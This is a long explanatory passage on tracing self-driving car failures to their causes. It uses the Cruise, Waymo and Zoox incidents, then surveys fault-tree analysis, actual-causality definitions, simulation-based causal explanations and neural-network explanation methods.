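The Uber system never correctly identified the woman, but a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did identify the pedestrian it hit in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had first hit her and knocked her into the Cruise car's path (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then, according to Luu's notes on the investigation, it started moving again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

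Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other driver hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but not when a person is under the car.

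A crash tally would list this as one collision with an injury, started by a human driver. It would not separate the impact from the dragging, which a different response by the software could have prevented even if the impact was unavoidable. The example safety case for the pedestrian-braking car has the same gap, because its claims cover braking before a collision but not what the car does when a person is lying underneath it.

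Other companies can look for the same weakness in their own cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, disclosed that a stationary car might move off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. Zoox said that if the person is there because of a collision, a separate system detects the impact and alerts remote staff. The Cruise crash is a reason to examine such a system closely, because the car detected that it had hit something but assessed the impact incorrectly.

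The investigation depended heavily on Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to Electrek (2024), the company said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but they received only part of it because of connection problems. Cruise also commissioned the two reports on which Koopman (2024) based a safety analysis of the crash. One is an 86-page review by Exponent, which is redacted in its public version, and the other is a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

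### Waymo and the school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used bus cameras to document at least 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Nobody was hurt, but according to the district's lawyer, one car passed while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

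Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the feature made the car move. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so retesting it on its own might not have revealed the problem.

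Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to this cause, the last from 14 November.

*US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026) reports that the Austin school district, in a letter of 20 November, counted five more violations that month after Waymo's software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, since the update took almost two weeks to reach the whole fleet. That delay cannot explain the later violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count was 23 by the end of January and that violations had continued after the December recall. Atlanta's schools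 had recorded nine since May 2025, and any that occurred before the August release must have had another cause.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later case in which an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

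Nothing in that account suggests that the software had registered the car as blocking the bus. The car stopped, as the repaired software should have made it do, then went on because a person gave it a wrong answer. To a bystander, this would have looked the same as the September failures, but preventing it would require a different change, perhaps to what the remote worker could see or to the rule that let one mistaken answer send the car past the bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked for a detailed description of remote workers' role and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

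Waymo's vehicles may also have had difficulty recognising the bus's signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met with the district in December to review data on various light patterns and conditions.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the software update was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

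These later failures show that the update did not make Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses reliably. Waymo could have misunderstood the fault it had found in October, repaired it incompletely, or left other faults that produced the same behaviour. The January case is good evidence that at least one other fault existed. In a safety case, evidence that Waymo removed the August fault would not be enough to show that its cars obey school-bus signals, because another fault could still make them disobey.

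The fix may have reduced violations even though most incidents came after it. The August software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, whereas NHTSA's count may cover most of a year afterwards. NHTSA has not published its total, but to take invented numbers, if there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in about 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%.

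Crash statistics do not include these incidents because Waymo reported no collisions. A comparison with human drivers could also be misleading. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January, so Waymo's car was hardly worse than the traffic around it. But unlike one person's bad driving habits, the mistake spread to about 3,000 cars within weeks through the August software release.

### Recalls that give only part of the cause

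The NTSB never investigates most failures, and for those the main public document is a recall filing. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed motorway construction areas 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into Closed Highway Construction Lanes* quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

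That "and/or" covers two different faults. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone needs better detection, but one that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else needs to weigh dangers differently, and more training images of traffic cones would not help. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* is more definite about Phoenix and states that the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs.

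Waymo's filing on flooded roads doesn't state a cause, but it allows a similar distinction between detecting a hazard and responding to it. On 20 April 2026, one of the company's cars met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The fault was therefore probably in the car's response. The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car but let it continue.

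Zoox also left the box blank after one of its cars drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire in June. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) mentions a root-cause investigation of about two weeks, but the defect description states only that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. This identifies a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency, but an assessor would still not know whether steam or thick fog could cause the same failure.

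Waymo first responded to both the floods and the construction zones by narrowing the operational design domain. It kept cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding and restricted motorway driving. Such restrictions can prevent harm before anyone has found the fault in the software, if the company can predict where the dangerous conditions will occur.

### What one case can prove

A single well-documented failure can disprove a general claim. After Tempe, nobody could reasonably claim that Uber's system would predict the path of every pedestrian it detected in time. But investigators work backwards from a known outcome, which makes some decisions look worse than they did beforehand. Uber's one-second delay seems indefensible to anyone who knows that a pedestrian died. Yet needless hard braking also injures people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes workplace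 records showing dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in a single year, caused by sudden stops and other mistakes. We cannot learn from a report on one death how many injuries the delay prevented. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, despite the outcome. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and with too few other safeguards.

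Hindsight also affects which cause gets the most attention. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, and Volvo's emergency braking would have saved her in most of the simulations. The NTSB called the operator's inattention the probable cause and treated the loss of the emergency braking as an added risk. That ranking reflects a judgement about responsibility and prevention as well as physics.

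Dependence on company data is harder to correct. In Tempe, the NTSB could check Uber's account against Volvo's modules, phone records and road tests, but only Uber could supply the classifications that the explanation depends on. In Austin, bus cameras gave investigators an independent record of what Waymo's cars did, but not of why. To find out why, NHTSA asked Waymo for video, the paths that each car had planned and predicted, and a brief explanation of the car's decisions. The public explanation of the August fault is still Waymo's. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, and the software it explains may no longer be in use by then.

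Case reports are also poor evidence of how often a failure happens. Waymo says its cars safely encounter school buses thousands of times every week. If so, a few dozen known violations would be well under 1% of encounters, but most of the known violations are ones that a camera happened to record. Investigators studied the Tempe crash because somebody died. To learn how common its cause was, Uber would have had to search the logs of all 50,000 runs for people the software kept reclassifying as they crossed, including those who crossed safely.

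## How can a single failure be traced to its cause?

Engineers usually start looking for causes before anything has gone wrong. One long-established tool is the fault tree, explained in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backward to the faults that could produce it. An OR gate joins faults that could each produce the event alone, and an AND gate joins faults that must occur together. For the pedestrian-braking car, the unwanted event might be "the car does not brake in time", with an OR gate joining "the brakes fail", "the detector misses the pedestrian" and "the guard rejects the image as unfamiliar".

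Failure mode and effects analysis works forward, from each part's known ways of failing to the effect on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any amplifier failure brought the system down, the system's chance of failing would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, and the system keeps working on the other amplifier. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring the system down, and the analyst cautiously assumes the same of the remaining 5%. The system's chance of failing is then about 2 in 10,000. This figure covers only single faults, since the method examines one fault at a time.

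Both methods depend on knowing how the parts can fail. Engineers can list how amplifiers fail because they have seen many of them fail. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the American nuclear regulator, tells the analyst to choose a limit of resolution, meaning the smallest parts that the analysis will consider, and to assume no knowledge of anything below it. In a car that relies on a neural network, the limit is usually the network itself. The tree can include "the detector misses the pedestrian", but nobody can fill in the branches below that. A fault tree also contains only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. Before the Tempe crash, an analyst at Uber could easily have left out "the system discards the pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassifies her".

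System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to faults of that kind, because it also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, though they are not neutral about their own method.

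STPA could lead the car's engineers to ask what happens if the detector misses a person on the road, and to add a safeguard. It would not show them why the detector would miss someone. These analyses are done in advance, so none of them can establish which of the possible causes led to a particular failure.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. From lowest to highest, they are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence that answers questions at one level generally cannot answer questions at a higher one.

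Association describes what tends to occur together. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where we observe x. A log of the car's failures shows associations, which can mislead us about causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses 10% of people in dark coats and 2% of everyone else, regardless of the sun's position. A quarter of its encounters happen in low sun, and 80% of the pedestrians in those encounters wear dark coats because most of them happen in winter. In the other encounters, 40% do. The log will then show a miss rate of 8.4% in low sun and 5.2% otherwise, although the sun has no effect on detection.

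For an intervention, Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x on purpose instead of waiting for it to occur. Sometimes this can be calculated from a log. If one other variable, *z*, accounts for the misleading pattern, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of *z*. Here *z* is the coat, and half of all the pedestrians wear a dark one. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 6%, for low sun and for high sun alike, so the apparent effect disappears. But it gives the right answer only if the coat is the only thing that needs adjusting for, and Pearl points out that in a case like this the data cannot confirm that assumption. Raising the sun in a simulator avoids the problem.

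Counterfactuals concern one case that has already happened, such as whether the low sun made the detector miss this particular woman. Suppose the sun does matter, and experiments show 10 misses per 100 pedestrians in low sun and 5 when engineers raise it. Those 5 may be people the detector would miss in any light, in which case the low sun made the difference for only 5 of the 10. Or they may be 5 other people, whom it misses only when the sun is high, in which case the low sun made the difference for all 10. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured averages.

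In Pearl's example of a drug trial, researchers cannot go back to patients who took the drug and see how they would have done without it. A simulated car is an exception because engineers can rerun the same scene with only the sun changed.

### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

Actual causality is the study of what caused a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts it with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A claim of actual causality would be that faulty brakes, not the rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused this accident.

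The obvious test is whether the accident would have happened but for the faulty brakes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used in injury lawsuits. It fails when there are two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose the low sun and the dirt on the camera's lens were each enough to hide the woman from the camera. She would still have been hidden if either one were removed, so the test identifies no cause for the failure.

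Halpern and Pearl proposed a better definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In Halpern's simpler version of 2015, a fact or a combination of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both really occurred.
- Changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the combination would do.

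By this definition the sun and the dirt together caused the miss, and each was part of the cause.

Holding other facts fixed deals with a different puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because no choice of facts to hold fixed makes the bottle survive if he does not throw.

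A car can fail in the same way. Suppose the detector misses the backlit woman, but the guard would have discarded the detection if there had been one. Halpern's definition counts the detector's miss as a cause but not the guard, because the guard never had a detection to discard. That might be the right answer for a court. But if engineers repaired only the detector, the car still would not brake. To prevent the failure, they need to know everything that has to change, including the guard.

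The answer also depends on which variables the analyst puts in the model. If the model records who threw but not whose rock hit, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causality is the right one, and that the most he can hope to show is that it is useful.

### Rerunning a crash with obstacles removed

Until recently, researchers had applied this theory mostly to simple systems such as image classifiers. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), at King's College London and Rice University, extended it to a self-driving car in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. Their car drives along a track scattered with round obstacles in LiteRacer, a simple open-source simulator. A neural network receives the lidar readings and controls steering and acceleration. The method does not need to look inside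 the network. It goes as follows:

1. Search for a layout of obstacles in which the car crashes.
2. Remove some of the obstacles, leave everything else alone and run the simulation again.
3. Check whether the same crash happens.
4. Repeat with other selections, and look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces it.

Only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash can be part of the explanation. If the car crashes early, obstacles at the far end of the track did not influence the crash.

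Deciding what counts as the same crash is harder. In one example from Elimelech and colleagues, the car still crashes after they remove the second obstacle, but it hits something else. An analyst who recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would wrongly conclude that the second obstacle had nothing to do with the original accident. Requiring an identical path wouldn't work either, because the slightest change to the scene alters the path. Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle, and they leave users to choose a suitable rule for other systems. For the pedestrian-braking car, a rule might distinguish failing to detect the pedestrian from detecting her too late.

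### Enough for the crash, or needed for it

That method finds obstacles that are enough to reproduce a crash. In a second paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing these obstacles may not tell an engineer how to avoid the crash, so they define two kinds of explanation.

Let A be the set of obstacles in the original scene. For any subset S of A, let F(S) = 1 if the original crash happens when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

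- S is a sufficient explanation if F(S) = 1, and F(T) = 0 for every smaller set T within S.
- N is a necessary explanation if F(A − N) = 0, and F(A − M) = 1 for every smaller set M within N.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash.

In the worked example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 from the original scene does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they form a necessary explanation, although on their own they would not be enough to cause the crash.

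Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, but this doesn't establish that removing it would also prevent the crash. It would if there were no other sufficient sets and if adding an obstacle could never prevent a crash. But an extra obstacle can make the car steer differently and miss the one it would have hit, so only another simulation could show whether removing obstacle 5 prevents the crash. Yaacov and colleagues stress that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other.

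The term "necessary" is a little too strong. A scene can have several necessary explanations, and removing any one of them is enough to prevent the original crash. The definition also doesn't rule out other crashes, so the car might avoid obstacle 6 and hit obstacle 9 instead.

To measure how much each obstacle mattered, Yaacov and colleagues use the degree of responsibility, an idea from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive. If the result is 11–0, a single voter becomes decisive only after five others have switched sides, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. For obstacles, the formula is

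responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle)

An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation scores 0. In the worked example, obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Obstacle 6 scores 1 because it is the one the car hit, and removing it makes that collision impossible. This explanation is useless to an engineer, so in their experiments Yaacov and colleagues never remove the obstacle that the car hit.

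All this assumes that the analyst knows what the scene was like. After a real accident, rain may have washed the lens before anyone inspected it. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a measure for such cases called "blame", which averages an element's responsibility over the possible situations, weighted by how likely each is. If the lens was dirty, the sun and the dirt each have a responsibility of 1/2, and if it was clean, the sun has 1 and the dirt has 0. An investigator who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would assign blame of 3/4 to the sun and 1/4 to the dirt.

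### How many simulations does it take?

Fifteen obstacles can be present or absent in 32,768 combinations, and each additional obstacle doubles the number. Both papers therefore avoid testing every combination. The algorithm removes obstacles at random in a limited number of runs and estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the removals that changed the outcome. It then adds obstacles to a set, from highest responsibility to lowest, until the set passes the test, and finally tries to make the set smaller. A poor estimate of responsibility makes the search longer, but the algorithm still finds a valid explanation as long as the car can complete an empty track.

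Elimelech and colleagues tested the search for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination of those the car had observed took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 399, including 200 for the initial sample, and found equally small sets. With 6 obstacles, the guided search was not worthwhile because trying every combination took only 64 runs. Cutting the initial sample to 100 runs in the 15-obstacle scenes made the ranking so poor that the search took 1,261 runs, more than trying every combination.

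The tests of necessary explanations were much larger. Yaacov and colleagues used 12 tracks in LiteRacer and 3 in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator, with 100 failing scenes per track and between 15 and 19 obstacles in each scene. They compared the guided search with an exhaustive one that tried small sets first and stopped at the first success. The guided search needed fewer runs on average for every track and number of obstacles, but the saving varied enormously:

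| Setting | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long and wide lane-shift track, 15 obstacles | 161 runs | 52 runs |
| LiteRacer, short and narrow segmented track, 19 obstacles | 3,169 runs | 2,305 runs |
| MetaDrive, curved track, 19 obstacles | 340 runs | 324 runs |

The 5% saving in the last row is hardly worth the extra programming. The savings were generally smaller in MetaDrive, so they may be smaller still in the detailed simulators that car companies use, where each run is likely to take more computing time.

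### Finding a nearby scene in which the car succeeds

Engineers may also want a counterfactual scene, which closely resembles the original but does not lead to the failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool for finding one. It uses passing and failing simulations to learn which inputs tend to lead to failure. It then proposes a small change to a failing input and reruns the simulation to see whether the change prevents the failure.

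One of Ghazal and colleagues' examples is an automatic gearbox whose engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute. Each test specifies seven throttle values and three brake values over 50 seconds. After a failed test, DeCaF changed two of the throttle values and one of the brake values, and the engine stayed within its limit. It also produced a readable rule, which includes keeping the throttle at or below 54.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, for roughly the first seven seconds. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that such rules can help engineers tell a real fault from a test outside the conditions the system was designed for.

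Yaacov and colleagues compared their approach, which first finds necessary explanations and then moves only the obstacles in them, with DeCaF and with a method that moves obstacles at random. Each method had 400 simulation runs per crash. In LiteRacer, their approach and the random method always found a scene without the original crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs succeeded most often.

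Random changes avoided the crash every time in LiteRacer, so finding some way to avoid it was easy. The advantage of necessary explanations was smaller changes. For scenes with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original across the 15 tracks was about 0.28 with necessary explanations, 0.44 with DeCaF and 0.79 with random changes, counting only crashes for which all three methods succeeded. With just 100 runs per crash, necessary explanations and DeCaF did about equally well.

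The comparison probably makes the new approach look somewhat better than it is. Ghazal and colleagues designed DeCaF for signals that vary over time, such as a throttle setting, and the researchers behind the new approach adapted it to the positions of obstacles. They chose the version that had succeeded most often in Ghazal and colleagues' tests, but the best version for gearboxes may not be the best for obstacle courses.

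### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention. A parked van that hides a pedestrian might be harmless half a metre further back, and an analysis that can only delete the van would never discover this. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore allow obstacles to move in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*. They redefine responsibility as

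responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

where *d* is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and avoids the crash. The less the scene has to change, the closer the score is to 1.

In one scene, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five score 1 under the old definition. Under the new one, the estimated scores are 0.36 for obstacle 0, 0.38 for 5, 0.55 for 7, 0.90 for 8 and 0.66 for 9. A score of 0.90 means a change of about 0.11 was enough, while 0.36 means it took about 1.8. The three highest-scoring obstacles, 7, 8 and 9, together form the scene's only sufficient explanation. In tests with 10 to 14 obstacles on 15 tracks, finding sufficient explanations also took fewer runs with the new scores than with the old ones. The new scores were better at ranking the obstacles that appear in sufficient explanations ahead of the rest in 74 of 75 settings,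 and tied in the other.

The same scene shows a weakness in the idea of a sufficient explanation. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. But if only obstacle 0 is removed from the full scene, the car does not crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Presumably the car takes a different path without obstacle 0, and the remaining obstacles keep it from crashing. So a "sufficient" set is sufficient only when nothing else is on the track. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that they test each set only against the empty track. The paper on necessary explanations therefore goes too far when it informally describes such a set as enough even if everything else changes.

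### From the scene to the controller

These methods identify parts of the scene, such as obstacles 1 and 3. Engineers can't remove obstacles from real roads, so they still have to find out what is wrong with the controller. Perhaps the network brakes too late when a gap narrows, or it was trained on too few tracks with obstacles on both sides. Either fault could produce the same explanation. In Tempe, a method that deleted things from the scene could have found that the crash would not have happened without the woman, and perhaps not without her bicycle. It would not have found that the software was discarding her past positions, because that is not part of the scene.

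The same reasoning can apply to software if engineers can switch its parts on and off. Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with three software changes made together. Three changes allow eight combinations, and Uber had results only for the original software and the version with all three changes. Simulating the other six would have shown which combinations were enough to make the car brake in time.

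A neural network has no switches for keeping past positions or recognising backlit people, but engineers can replace its whole output with the correct answer and see whether the car then brakes. This at least shows whether the fault lies in the network or after it. To look further inside the network, they need other techniques, such as feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output.

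More basically, engineers need a simulator that reproduces the failure. One that models the sensors as perfect, as Volvo's did for the Tempe crash, could never explain a failure to detect a pedestrian in glare. The three King's College papers also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. If sensor noise makes the car crash in 6 runs out of 10, one successful run after removing an obstacle is weak evidence that the obstacle caused the crash. Engineers would have to repeat each test many times and compare the crash rates.

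Real traffic adds a difficulty, because the obstacles in these experiments stay still and do not affect each other. If an engineer deletes a lorry from a recording of a busy road, the car behind it no longer has a reason to slow down. Keeping that car's recorded movements creates a scene that could not have occurred, but letting the car react changes two things at once. Elimelech and colleagues plan to develop causal models that can represent events over time.

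The tests so far show that the algorithms find valid explanations and often save computing time, but not that engineers given these explanations find faults sooner or that the repaired controllers crash less.

Engineers can test whether an explanation applies beyond the crash it came from. They could keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 where they are, place the others at random in 300 new layouts and count the crashes. If the car hits obstacle 6 in 250 of them, the three obstacles are a triggering condition that the safety case has to address. If it hits obstacle 6 in only 5, the explanation describes little more than the original scene. Even a high count would apply only to that stretch of track, because the method doesn't vary the track's shape.

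## What can methods for explaining neural networks reveal?

Suppose the engineers rerun the scene with the backlit woman, replace the detector's output with the correct answer, and find that the car now brakes. The fault is therefore in the detector, which is a neural network. Researchers have developed several families of methods for explaining what such a network does. These methods compute quite different things, but people tend to read every result as the reason for the output.

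In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish local explanations of a single output from global explanations of the whole model. They expect accident investigators to need both.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If f(x) is the detector's pedestrian score for an image x, pixel *i* gets the value ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. For a two-pixel image with the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so a small change in the first pixel changes the score six times as much as the same change in the second.

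Gradients describe only small changes. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both pixels are 1. Dimming either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though blacking out both would reduce the score to zero. The "but-for" test fails in the same way when low sun and a dirty lens are each enough to hide the woman.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. The layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids that record where each pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, and then computes

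heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one map responds to legs and has weight 2, and another responds to bright sky and has weight −1. A square where the two maps have values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A square with values 0 and 4 gets −4, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. Engineers investigating a missed pedestrian therefore won't see the bright sky that lowered the score unless they compute the negative part separately.

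A third technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The procedure gives a heatmap for every layer as well as for the image.

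All these maps show which parts of an image mattered to the network's output, but not which features of those parts it used. A bright patch over the woman's legs could mean that the network relied on their shape, their contrast with the road or the colour of her trousers.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. SHAP applies this to a model's inputs. For *n* features, feature *i* gets

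φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their real values and the rest take values from a baseline, such as other images.

Take just two features, the woman's outline and her shadow on the road, with these invented scores:

| What the image keeps | Pedestrian score |
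|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Outline only | 0.5 |
| Shadow only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The outline adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The shadow adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the difference in output between the full image and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

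Integrated Gradients, another complete method, gradually changes a baseline image *b* into the real one and averages the gradient along the way. Pixel *j* gets (xⱼ − bⱼ) times that average. In the example where the score was capped at 1, the method gives each pixel 0.5 instead of zero, using a black baseline.

The scores from both methods depend on what replaces a removed feature. Removing a shadow from a photograph means putting something in its place, and a grey patch may give different scores from a piece of another street. SHAP also needs a very large number of combinations when the features are pixels, so in practice software hides whole blocks of the image and estimates the rest.

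### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to the input that would alter the output:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ threshold

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when 0.6 × contrast + 0.2 × height reaches 0.5, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The woman has a contrast of 0.3 and a height of 0.5, so her score is 0.28. Raising the contrast to 0.67 would be enough for the detector to report her, but no increase in height would be, since even the maximum height gives a score of only 0.38. This answers the engineers' question more directly than a heatmap does, because it describes a case in which the detector succeeds.

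With real images, the smallest change that alters the output is often useless as an explanation. McDermid and colleagues note that noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier fail, and the same kind of noise can turn a miss into a detection. Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, often using a second network to generate them. That network may brighten the woman's coat and soften the glare at the same time, so the engineers would still have to change each separately to see its effect.

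### Concepts and internal features

Safety arguments are hard to make in terms of pixels, so concept-based methods test how a network responds to concepts engineers can name, such as "backlit". In TCAV, the best-known of these methods, engineers collect images with and without the concept and record the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its neurons produce. They then find the direction *v* in which the two groups differ. The dot product of *v* and the gradient of the pedestrian score shows whether making the activations "more backlit" would raise or lower the score. If *v* is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (−2, 1), the result is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, so the score falls. The TCAV score is the share of pedestrian images with a positive result, which makes the explanation global.

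Engineers have to think of a concept before they can look for it. If most of their backlit examples also contain long shadows, the direction they find in the network's activations may represent shadows as much as backlighting.

Methods for finding internal features do not require a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations *a* of the first as

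a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is the strength of one feature. Training makes nearly all the strengths zero for any given image. Researchers then look at the images in which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

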